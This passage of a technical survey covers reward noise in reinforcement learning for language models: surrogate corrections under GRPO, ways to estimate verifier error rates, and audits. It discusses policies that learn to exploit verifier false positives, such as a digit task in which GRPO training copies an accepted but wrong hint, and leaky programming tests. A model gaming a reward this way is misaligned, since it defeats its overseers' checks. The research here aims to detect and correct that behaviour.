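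The correction made a large difference in CartPole, a game in which the agent balances a pole and earns +1 for every step, up to 200 steps. Wang and colleagues changed some of these rewards to −1. If 70% of the rewards change, the average step earns −0.4, and the agent earns the most by dropping the pole at once. The surrogate turns an observed +1 into 5.67 and leaves −1 unchanged, so the average step earns +1 again. At the highest of three noise levels, a deep Q-network averaged 17 points with the noisy rewards and 186 with the surrogate. At the lowest level, the averages were 187 and 200.

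Errors do so much harm in this game because they shift the reward of every step, and the agent controls the number of steps. Results from games don't carry over directly to language models, because a language model usually gets one reward per response, and GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes any shift that all the responses share.

Wang and colleagues trained agents with PPO on five Atari games. With the true confusion matrix, the surrogate raised the average score by 70% at an error rate of 10% and by 120% at 30%. With an estimated matrix, the gains were 85% and 81%. The estimate did better than the true matrix at the lower rate, which suggests that chance accounts for part of these differences. In some games, agents trained on the surrogate beat agents trained on the true reward. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the extra randomness helps exploration.

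Chen et al. (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, later studied a more general class of unknown errors. Their method estimates the distribution of rewards during training. It had the highest return, or tied for the highest, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method.

### The corrected verdict and why GRPO cancels it

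For a verifier that gives 0 or 1, the surrogate is

r̂ = (r − ρ₊) / J.

With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3, J is 0.5. An accepted response scores 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a rejected one scores −0.2/0.5 = −0.4. The verifier accepts a correct response 70% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so the averages are

0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 1 for a correct response, and

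0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 0 for a wrong one.

In standard GRPO this correction has no effect, because subtracting the mean reward removes any constant that the correction adds, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor. For example, if the verifier accepts 4 of 16 responses, the corrected rewards have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.87. An accepted response then gets an advantage of (1.6 − 0.1)/0.87 = 1.73 and a rejected one gets −0.58, the same as with the original rewards of 1 and 0. The correction would make a difference only if J were negative, which would reverse every advantage, but El Mansouri and colleagues assume that J is positive.

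They propose to keep the corrected rewards but divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. Corrected rewards vary because some responses are right and others wrong, and also because verdicts flip. The flips contribute a variance of ρ₋(1 − ρ₋)/J² for a correct response and ρ₊(1 − ρ₊)/J² for a wrong one. Subtracting this contribution leaves

Z = Var(r̂) − [r̄ρ₋(1 − ρ₋) + (1 − r̄)ρ₊(1 − ρ₊)] / J²,

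where r̄, the mean corrected reward of the group, serves as an estimate of the policy's accuracy on the prompt. In the example, on a problem that the policy solves half the time, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.99. The flips account for 0.74, which leaves 0.25, the variance of the true rewards. GRPO then divides by √Z, or 0.5, instead of 0.99.

Z is right on average, but it can be far off in a small group. El Mansouri and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt. If the verifier accepts four of the five, r̄ is 1.2, which is impossible for an accuracy, and Z is −0.08. The algorithm replaces negative values of Z with a small positive floor, so the size of the update depends on the floor. With a floor of 0.01, the rejected response would get an advantage of −16, compared with −2 in ordinary GRPO. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, 31% of groups have exactly four acceptances.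 El Mansouri and colleagues also capped the norm of each gradient, which probably limited most of these large updates.

Dr. GRPO needs no such estimate because it does not divide by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, the corrected reward gives the same expected gradient as a perfect verifier would.

### Results with flipped verdicts and with reward models

In their first experiment, El Mansouri and colleagues flipped verdicts themselves and used the true error rates to correct for the flips. The table gives Dr. GRPO's accuracy on GSM8K with the correction and, in brackets, the gain over the uncorrected run.

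| False positives / false negatives | 1/J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 5% / 15% | 1.25 | 71.8% (+0.7) | 70.6% (+10.4) |
| 10% / 20% | 1.43 | 71.2% (+1.8) | 71.0% (+11.2) |
| 20% / 30% | 2 | 70.6% (+4.7) | 68.5% (+15.5) |
| 30% / 40% | 3.3 | 68.3% (+6.1) | 54.7% (+4.5) |
| 40% / 50% | 10 | 56.3% (+8.0) | 38.5% (+3.6) |

On the harder MATH problems, the gains were 3.6 to 6.7 points for two larger Qwen3 models and less than one point for Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy the noise had barely reduced. In one test of standard GRPO with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, dividing by √Z raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.7% to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% of the run without flips.

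The second set of experiments used existing reward models as verifiers. El Mansouri and colleagues counted a positive score as an acceptance and estimated one pair of error rates for each reward model from labeled examples. The table gives the results for Dr. GRPO.

| Task and reward model | False positives / false negatives | Policy | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% / 32% | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
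| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% / 32% | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 2% / 39% | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, AceMath-7B-RM | 2% / 39% | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| APPS (programming), RM-Mistral-7B | 53% / 23% | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| APPS (programming), RM-Mistral-7B | 53% / 23% | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

AceMath has a higher J than the other mathematics reward model (0.59 against 0.46), but both policies learned less from it. A single pair of error rates evidently omits something important about how these reward models err.

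El Mansouri and colleagues also ran standard GRPO with corrected rewards and the usual division by the rewards' standard deviation. By their own algebra, this gives the same updates as no correction, so runs with and without it should have been identical apart from rounding. With Llama3.1-8B-ORM as the verifier, however, accuracy was 76.5% without the correction and 72.8% with it. This 3.7-point gap is more likely due to chance than to correcting the mean alone, which they took to be the cause. They used a single seed for every setting, and several of the gains they report are smaller than this gap.

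### A correction that needs only the false negative rate

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two corrections for RLVR in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The backward correction is the corrected reward r̂. The forward correction reweights each response so that the expected update points in the direction of the correct gradient, and it requires only the false negative rate.

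One rate is enough because the weights only have to make correct responses average to zero. Giving accepted responses the weight ρ₋ and rejected ones the weight −(1 − ρ₋) achieves this. With the rates from the example, the weights are 0.3 and −0.7, and their averages are

0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 for a correct response, and

0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.5 for a wrong one.

In general the second average is −J. The updates lower the probability of wrong responses and don't act directly on correct ones, which become more likely because the probabilities must add up to one. The false positive rate affects only the size of the updates.

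These weights are the observed reward minus 1 − ρ₋. Subtracting a constant from every reward never changes the expected policy gradient, so the average update is the same as with the uncorrected reward, and it already points in the right direction when J is positive. The constant does affect how much the updates vary. The weights for acceptance and rejection stay 1 apart at any error rate, whereas the backward correction sets them 1/J apart. This would explain why Cai and colleagues found the forward correction more stable under heavy noise.

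According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel them. Both corrections improved on uncorrected training in mathematics. The largest gain Gupta and Joshi report came from a test in which false negatives depended on the answer's format. The forward correction scored 31.2 in that test, compared with 20.4 for uncorrected training. The theory cannot explain this gain because it assumes that errors do not depend on format.

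With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. On the MATH-500 test set, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.90. The correction is therefore small, since dividing by J raises the rewards by only 12%.

### The correction as a larger step

Subtracting the group mean from the corrected rewards gives

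r̂ᵢ − mean(r̂) = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / J.

The false positive rate has dropped out, and with one pair of rates for all prompts, J is the same number everywhere. For Dr. GRPO, the corrected objective is therefore

(1/J) × [uncorrected reward term − Jβ × KL penalty].

A developer could get the same result without any correction by multiplying the learning rate by 1/J and the KL coefficient by J. For error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the learning rate would double and the KL coefficient would halve. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the correction of Cai and colleagues as "effectively a change in learning rate" in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. *Noise-corrected GRPO* likewise proves that using the wrong error rates only rescales the update.

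El Mansouri and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam, which largely cancels constant factors such as 1/J. Apart from updates that hit the cap on the gradient norm, the main remaining change is a weaker KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005 instead of 0.01 in the example. If J is positive, the correction does not change which responses in a group the update favors.

The reported gains are still unlikely to be pure chance. El Mansouri and colleagues compared their full method with uncorrected training 25 times, excluding a shorter test of clipping, and the full method had higher accuracy every time. But they ran no control with a larger learning rate or a smaller KL coefficient, and tuning those two settings on the noisy reward might have worked just as well. The gains therefore don't show that knowing the error rates helped.

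The 50-update clipping test fits this reading. The table gives Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K without and with the correction.

| False positives / false negatives | No clipping | Standard PPO clipping | Tight clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 51.3% → 58.0% | 57.0% → 61.0% | 50.3% → 51.4% |
| 20% / 30% | 47.0% → 52.8% | 53.8% → 58.8% | 43.6% → 44.4% |
| 30% / 40% | 41.8% → 47.4% | 48.5% → 56.2% | 34.4% → 33.1% |

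The correction gave almost no improvement under tight clipping, which allows only small steps. This is expected if the correction works by taking larger steps. Standard clipping alone helped about as much as the correction alone, but using both worked best, so the correction is not just a substitute for clipping.

Some of the results fit neither explanation. According to the formula for the end point under a KL penalty, a coefficient of 0.01 is already too small to matter at most of these noise levels, so halving it should change little. Llama-3.2-1B also did up to 5.4 points better with corrected rewards than with a perfect verifier. Removing a bias cannot produce that gain, because on average the corrected run has the same gradient and penalty as the run with a perfect verifier. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. Each setting had only one seed,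 so the run with the perfect verifier may instead have scored low by chance.

For standard GRPO, dividing by √Z enlarges the step by a factor that differs between prompts. If both error rates are 20%, it multiplies the advantages by about 1.7 on a problem the policy solves half the time and by 6.8 on one it solves 1% of the time. This gives hard problems the weight they would have with a perfect verifier, but it also magnifies the updates in which most accepted responses are wrong.

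### When the rates differ between prompts

A correction with separate rates for each prompt would change the balance between prompts in Dr. GRPO too. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. If it made no false positives, J would be 0.51 on the hard problems and 0.99 on the easy ones, so the hard problems would have about half the influence they should. Dividing by each prompt's own J removes this imbalance, but dividing by one overall J does not. The theory of El Mansouri and colleagues allows the rates to vary by prompt, but their experiments used one pair of rates for all prompts.

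Separate rates matter most where J is negative. If a question's reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct response, so J is minus the false positive rate. Only a correction that uses that question's own rates would reverse the update. A correction that uses an overall rate enlarges the wrong update along with all the others. In practice, a developer who knew which references were wrong would fix or delete them.

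Knowing the exact error rates for each prompt is not enough when errors depend on the response. A string matcher that accepts "1/2" and rejects "0.5" needs a different correction for each, although both answers are correct. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that a widely used set of programming tests has false positives of this kind, because the tests accept the same wrong programs every time. With the rates from the example, such a program would receive a corrected reward of 1.6 on every attempt. Corrected rewards for wrong programs average zero only across many different programs, and they no longer do if the policy starts writing the accepted ones more often.

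### The cost of a small J and the tests that failed

As J approaches zero, the corrected rewards become very large and noisy. The table assumes equal false positive and false negative rates.

| Error rate | J | Accepted response | Rejected response | Variance from flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 |
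| 40% | 0.2 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 6.0 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 |

The true reward has a variance of at most 0.25, so at an error rate of 45% the flips contribute about 100 times as much variance. Dividing by J enlarges the useful part of the update and the noise equally, so it neither causes this imbalance nor reduces the number of responses needed for a precise update. With a fixed learning rate, however, the larger rewards produce large steps in nearly random directions. Wang and colleagues suggest training on a weighted average of the observed and corrected rewards. With a group mean and a single J, this is equivalent to choosing a step size between those the two rewards would produce.

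Zhu and Kang (2026) report the clearest failures in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, half of which had one of the model's own wrong answers as the reference. Cai and colleagues' forward correction did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO, even when given the true noise rates. All five modified algorithms in the test, including this one, finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO trained on correct references.

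Zhu and Kang also tested the forward correction on human errors. They took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 62% of them. Models trained with the correction on the original data were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the repaired data. For uncorrected GRPO, the gap was 5.7 to 12.1 points, and on one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the correction did significantly worse than no correction. The errors affect only particular questions, so the verifier's J is high on some questions and zero or negative on others, and an overall error rate cannot represent this variation.

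Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger. The error rates would not stay fixed in such a test. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, and its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps. A correction based on the initial rates would soon be very inaccurate, and one that tracked the change would divide by a J close to zero.

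## Estimating the error rates

The corrections for noisy rewards require the false positive rate ρ₊, the false negative rate ρ₋ or both, and a developer rarely knows either in advance. Under strong assumptions, the developer can estimate the rates from the noisy labels alone. Otherwise, the developer needs trusted labels, several annotators or test cases with known answers.

### What noisy labels reveal on their own

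If errors are class-conditional, input x has a positive recorded label with probability

p̃(x) = ρ₊ + J · p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that its true label is positive. A developer can estimate p̃ by fitting a model to the noisy labels, but this leaves p, ρ₊ and ρ₋ unknown.

Inputs whose true label is certain, known as anchor points, resolve the ambiguity. Where p(x) = 0, p̃(x) equals ρ₊, and where p(x) = 1, it equals 1 − ρ₋. The developer does not have to know which inputs are anchor points, because as long as J is positive, p̃ is lowest where p(x) = 0 and highest where p(x) = 1. If p̃ ranges from 0.2 to 0.7, then ρ₊ is 0.2 and ρ₋ is 0.3.

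Scott, Blanchard and Handy (2013) proved in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that a slightly weaker condition, which they called mutual irreducibility, is enough. Under this condition, neither class's distribution of inputs can be a mixture that contains the other's. In effect, some inputs must come arbitrarily close to being certainly positive, and others to being certainly negative. Menon, van Rooyen, Ong and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, estimated the two error rates from the lowest and highest predictions of a model fitted to the noisy labels. A few bad predictions at the extremes can shift these estimates.

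Without anchor points, the estimates are too high. For example, if the true probabilities only run from 0.1 to 0.9 and the error rates are the same, p̃ runs from 0.25 to 0.65, and the developer would estimate error rates of 0.25 and 0.35. For preferences, an anchor point is a pair on which all careful people would agree. Without such pairs, the method counts honest disagreement as error.

Errors that vary from one response to another are much harder to estimate. Pan and colleagues start from the same equation with separate rates for each input:

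p̃(x) = ρ₊(x) + [1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x)] · p(x).

Each input now has one observable number and three unknowns. If a judge accepts a response 60% of the time, the response could be correct with a 40% false negative rate, or wrong with a 60% false positive rate. Collecting more verdicts would only make the 60% estimate more precise. Their method, CleanRM, therefore relies on some clean labels.

The anchor-point method can fail badly when the verdicts come from a string matcher. A string matcher gives a response the same verdict every time, so p̃ is always 0 or 1. A model that fits the verdicts perfectly would therefore imply that both error rates are zero, however many verdicts are wrong.

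### A small set of trusted labels

The most direct method is to collect responses whose correctness is known, run the verifier on them and count its mistakes. El Mansouri and colleagues proved how many examples this takes. To estimate J within a relative error of δ, with probability at least 1 − η, it is enough to have

m = 2 ln(4/η) / (δ²J²)

correct responses and the same number of wrong ones. For J = 0.5, a 10% tolerance and 95% confidence, this gives 2 × 4.38 / (0.01 × 0.25), or about 3,506 of each. At J = 0.1 the number rises to about 87,600, because the same absolute error is a larger share of a small J.

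El Mansouri and colleagues used 747 examples of each kind for their mathematics reward models. For this sample size, the formula guarantees only that the estimate of J is within 23.5% for one model and 18.4% for the other, but it is conservative because it has to hold for the worst possible error rates. With error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the usual normal approximation requires about 570 examples of each kind for 10% accuracy, so 747 was probably enough.

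A bigger concern is that the wrong answers were made by changing the numbers in correct answers or adding bugs to correct programs. A policy's own mistakes may be more plausible, and the verifier may accept them more often. The measured false positive rate of 2.0% for the reward model AceMath-7B-RM could therefore underestimate the rate during training.

Labelling the policy's own responses avoids this problem but can require more labels. If the policy solves 5% of the problems, a developer must label about 70,000 responses to find 3,506 correct ones. A developer who needs only the false negative rate can concentrate on rejected responses. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction of Cai and colleagues can use an estimate made during training. A small verifier model rechecks about 10% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejects, so the verifier's mistakes affect the estimate.

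Estimating a separate error rate for each response also requires trusted labels, but perhaps not many. Pan and colleagues set aside 5% of the UltraFeedback labels as clean, and the benefit of adding them to CleanRM levelled off once about 60% of them were used. Clean labels helped little when 5% of the other labels were flipped, and considerably more when 15% were. The flips were simulated, with probabilities based on a reward model's predictions, so errors with less regular causes may require more clean labels.

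### Several annotators and repeated scores

Annotators can also reveal one another's error rates without any trusted labels. Suppose three annotators label the same items, each with a fixed error rate eⱼ, and make their mistakes independently. Write aⱼ = 1 − 2eⱼ. The rate at which annotators i and j agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, is

cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ.

Three pairs of annotators give three equations, and solving them gives a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃. For example, if the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, the values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then a₁² = 0.64, so the first annotator's error rate is 10%, and the other two have rates of 20% and 30%. Two annotators would give only the product a₁a₂, so their agreement rate alone can't distinguish a careful annotator from a careless one.

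Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the general method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It estimates separate false positive and false negative rates for each annotator. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's rates by comparing their labels with that guess. It then recalculates the probability of each possible true label, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

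The method gives wrong estimates when annotators share mistakes. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 always give the same label and are wrong 30% of the time, while annotator 3 errs independently 20% of the time. The equations then give annotators 1 and 2 an error rate of zero and annotator 3, the most accurate of the three, a rate of 38%. Language models used as judges often share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine provided about as much information as two independent votes.

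The method also needs each annotator's individual labels, and it counts minority preferences as mistakes.

Having one judge score the same response repeatedly costs less than using several annotators, but it detects only resampled errors. If the judge errs independently on each pass 20% of the time, two passes disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of responses, and the developer can recover the 20% error rate from that figure. In the earlier example of ten responses, however, the judge made two mistakes on each pass, and the passes disagreed on two responses. The same calculation applied to 20% disagreement gives an error rate of 11% instead of the true 20%, because the judge accepted the lone colon both times and that repeated mistake produced no disagreement.

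### Test cases with known answers

To test for persistent errors, a developer can construct inputs for which the right verdict is certain. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a full stop or changing a fraction to a decimal. If a checker rejects one of these rewrites, that is a false negative, and no person has to judge the case. A developer can test for false positives in the same way, using rewrites that change the answer's value.

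The audit covered four checkers and produced 307,420 verdicts. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites they are meant to handle. Two configurations of one library, Math-Verify, had the two lowest rates and disagreed with each other on 49.9% of the cases. In the library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, so fairly simple clean-up code could prevent most of them.

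The test cases also revealed causes of error that an overall rate would hide. One checker accepted 16.0% of answers that were off by one, because it tolerates a relative difference of 0.01%. It accepted all of these answers when the reference was 10,000 or more and rejected all of them below that. It also crashed or ran out of time on 12.7% of equivalent answers, though it accepted the rest. If the training software gives a reward of zero when there is no verdict, those failures become false negatives.

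These percentages are not the error rates during training, because a policy does not produce every kind of rewrite equally often. Xin calls the results a lower bound on the false negative rate, since real responses also vary in ways that the test omits. That holds only if the policy produces the tested forms at least as often as they appear in the audit. For example, a policy that never ends its answers with a full stop would avoid many of these errors.

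### Measured error rates

Answer checkers' errors are mostly false negatives, while judging models' errors are mostly false positives. The table gives rates that Gupta and Joshi collected from several studies, together with the AceMath rates from El Mansouri and colleagues.

| Check | Task | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Rule-based checkers, averages | Mathematics | at most 1% of acceptances | 7–14% |
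| Rule-based checkers | General science | not given | 42–65% |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K, altered answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

An answer checker rejects any answer it can't match to the reference, so a correct answer in an unfamiliar format becomes a false negative. A judge can recognize such an answer, but it may accept a wrong solution that looks convincing. AceMath is an exception, although its low false positive rate was measured on artificially altered answers.

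Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, since a finite set of tests can miss a bug. The original MBPP tests accept 15.3% of a base model's programs that a larger set of tests rejects. Only about half of those programs were wrong on inspection, so the larger set also rejects some correct programs. Tests written by a language model can also err by rejecting correct programs. In one study of such tests for software repairs, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the error depends more on what a check examines and who built it than on the type of verifier.

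Some published figures are easy to mistake for error rates. In one audit, 38.5% of the 226,000 responses that a checker rejected were correct. Converting this to a false negative rate requires knowing what share of all responses the checker rejects. Assuming no false positives, the false negative rate is 20% if the checker rejects 40% of responses and 61% if it rejects 80%. In another study, an automated attacker searched for wrong patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and found a known-wrong one for 28.5% of sampled tasks. This figure measures how many test suites have a gap, not how often an ordinary policy's wrong patches pass.

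Error rates also differ by the form of the answer. In Xin (2026), *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, people labelled 5,556 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Exact string matching agreed with their labels on 75.9% of responses, and matching after cleaning up spaces and formatting agreed on 89.5%. For intervals and tuples, agreement was 63.5% with exact matching and 96.0% after clean-up. Numeric comparison was right on 99.2% of small numbers but only 75.0% of answers ending in a full stop. The sample deliberately included cases where the checkers disagreed, so the overall figures don't describe typical responses.

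Two annotators labelled 200 of those responses independently and agreed on every one, which Xin considers unusually high for this task. By comparison, OpenAI's contractors agreed on 72.6% of preference comparisons. Reference labels need checking even in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of human judgements on solution steps, are wrong.

Learned models that score individual steps miss many errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares such models on ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions. The best, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, found the first wrong step in 55% to 72% of the flawed solutions, depending on the set of problems, and approved 83% to 96% of the correct ones. An older model, Math-Shepherd, found the first wrong step in only 14% to 32% of the flawed solutions.

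### Why the rates change during training

An error rate depends on both the verifier and the responses it scores. The false positive rate is an average over the policy's wrong responses, so it changes when the policy starts making different mistakes, even if the verifier stays the same.

In the example of ten responses, the judge accepted one of the five wrong answers, the lone colon, so its false positive rate was 20%. If training eliminates the other four wrong answers but not the colon, that rate rises to 100%. With the false negative rate still at 20%, J falls from 0.6 to −0.2. Training could also lower an error rate. The matcher's false negative rate was 40% because it rejected the two correct answers written as "0.5", and this rate drops to zero if the policy learns to write fractions.

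In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the reference answers. The judges missed many more errors in solutions from stronger models, but accepted correct solutions only slightly more often. Gupta and Joshi report that in this study the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the solver became stronger, so the false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. However, the study compared different models, and a single model may not change as much during training.

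There is some evidence that error rates can rise during training, though they do not always. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a weak judge scored medical answers against a rubric. Among the criteria the judge newly counted as met, the share of wrong decisions rose from 39% to 65%, but a strong judge showed no such trend. Zhang found that leaky MBPP tests did not reward more wrong programs after 800 steps than at the start.

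Automatic labels for individual steps depend on the policy even before training begins. A common method samples several continuations from a step and labels the step correct if at least one of them reaches the right final answer. If a continuation succeeds with probability s, then K continuations give a positive label with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ.

With K = 8 continuations, a wrong step gets a positive label 57% of the time if the model recovers from it 10% of the time. For a stronger model that recovers 30% of the time, this rises to 94%. A correct step in a hard problem gets a negative label 43% of the time if only 10% of continuations succeed. Sampling more continuations reduces these false negatives but adds false positives.

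Xie and colleagues compared such labels with human ones. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.521 to 0.698, depending on which of seven models produced the continuations. They then stopped counting a continuation as a success if a language model found that it had explicitly corrected the step being labeled. This improved the labels from all seven models, although accuracy never exceeded 71%.

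In a second stage, Xie and colleagues trained a step-scoring model and replaced labels that differed greatly from its scores with those scores. They justify this by saying that little noise remains after the first stage, which is hard to reconcile with labels that still differ from human judgements about 30% of the time. Even so, the model's average F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 44.3 to 57.4.

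### Errors that occur together

GRPO samples several responses to the same problem, and they often share a format. If the checker can't read that format, it may misjudge all of them. Xin measured this in 24,998 groups of eight responses to mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors within a group. With that correlation, eight responses carry as much information about the error rate as

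8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent ones. A calibration set built from whole groups would therefore have to be almost five times as large. It is better to label one response to each of many problems.

The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for those with square roots. In a smaller sample from a 7-billion-parameter model, the overall correlation was 0.66. The stronger model's errors may be more tightly clustered, but Xin treats this result as preliminary.

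These figures don't prove that one error makes another more likely on the same problem. Suppose the checker makes no errors on half the problems and errs independently 60% of the time on the other half. Pooling all the groups would then show a correlation of 0.43, only because some problems are harder to check. A correction with separate error rates for each problem could handle this case, but not errors that depend on each other within a problem. Xin's analysis does not distinguish between the two cases.

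### What the training record cannot show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the record of a training run is not enough by itself to identify wrong acceptances, so a developer cannot find them just by looking for signs such as sudden jumps in reward. This holds even when the record contains every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters and gradients. The proof assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response, so the only uncertainty is which accepted responses are wrong.

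Their first result is that the training record alone cannot show whether the verifier accepts wrong responses. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier, but every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. If training starts in both from the same policy with the same random choices, the policies produce the same first response, the verifier gives it the same verdict, and the algorithm makes the same update. The same holds at every later step, so the two records are identical. Any alarm that uses only the record must therefore go off equally often in both worlds.

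Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong does not reveal which ones. Moya and colleagues show that any method of labelling an accepted response from the record will, in some possible world that also contains wrong acceptances, mislabel that response with probability at least one half.

The third result is that no rule based on the record is guaranteed to reduce wrong acceptances without also reducing correct responses. Suppose the verifier accepts responses A and B, only one of which is correct, and the record doesn't show which. An update that makes B less likely, but not A, reduces wrong acceptances if B is wrong, but it reduces correct responses if B is correct. The result also applies to penalties on how far the policy moves, since they use no information about correctness.

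These results are consistent with the theorems about anchor points because those theorems assume that errors are random and depend only on the true label, while Moya and colleagues allow the verifier's errors to follow any pattern. A developer who knows something about the task can also rule out some of the possible worlds. For example, a reader can tell that a lone colon is not a solution by using knowledge of mathematics rather than the verdicts.

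### What audits add

A developer can estimate how many accepted responses are wrong by auditing a random sample of them. If 300 randomly chosen accepted responses all prove correct, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted responses are wrong under the current policy. This audit doesn't measure false negatives, and the developer has to repeat it as the policy changes.

Moya and colleagues also use audits to change the update. Let g be the gradient of the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and let h be the gradient of the probability of the wrong responses that audits have found. Simply subtracting h from the update could make correct responses less likely too, because the same parameters produce both. Their method, projected audit correction, first removes the part of h that points along g. It then moves the parameters in the direction

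g − λh⊥,

where h⊥ is what remains of h and λ sets the strength of the correction. Since h⊥ is perpendicular to g, a small correction does not change the overall probability of acceptance. Every accepted response is either correct or wrong, so whatever probability the correction takes from wrong accepted responses goes to correct ones.

The verifier's reward may still push towards wrong responses. If audits cover all the wrong responses that the verifier accepts, the probability of those responses falls when

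λ‖h⊥‖² > h · g,

that is, when the correction outweighs this push. The probability of correct responses then rises. The guarantee applies to an exact, very small update, and the inequality may stop holding as the policy changes.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Its task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. The starting model had learned from a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the verifier accepts and 40% wrong responses that it rejects.

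After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter of them were. The second result is more useful, because a developer who audits every accepted response already knows its true reward and could train on that directly.

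A developer can audit a random sample of responses instead of all of them by dividing each wrong response's contribution to the estimate of h by its chance of being audited. At an audit rate of one quarter, each wrong response found counts four times, and the estimate is right on average. At a rate of 1%, each would count a hundred times, and the estimate could be so noisy that a single correction makes wrong responses more likely.

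## Why errors of equal frequency can harm, do nothing or help

In classification, a wrong label affects training in proportion to how often its example appears in the data, and that frequency is fixed. A wrong reward in policy optimization likewise affects training in proportion to how often the policy produces the response, but training changes that frequency, so the same error can help one policy and harm another.

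### One wrong reward, three policies

Suppose a policy chooses among three responses to a prompt: a good one with a true reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8 and a bad one with −1. The policy stores one number for each response, its logit, and each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Policy-gradient training with exact gradients changes the logit of response y at the rate

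π(y) · [r(y) − V],

where V is the policy's average reward. The bracket is the advantage. Even a response with a high advantage gains slowly if the policy rarely produces it.

Now suppose the reward model makes one mistake, giving the mediocre response a reward of −1. The table shows the policy's average true reward after 2,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Starting probabilities (good / mediocre / bad) | Correct rewards | Mediocre response gets −1 |
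|---|---|---|
| 1% / 49.5% / 49.5% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 49.5% / 1% / 49.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
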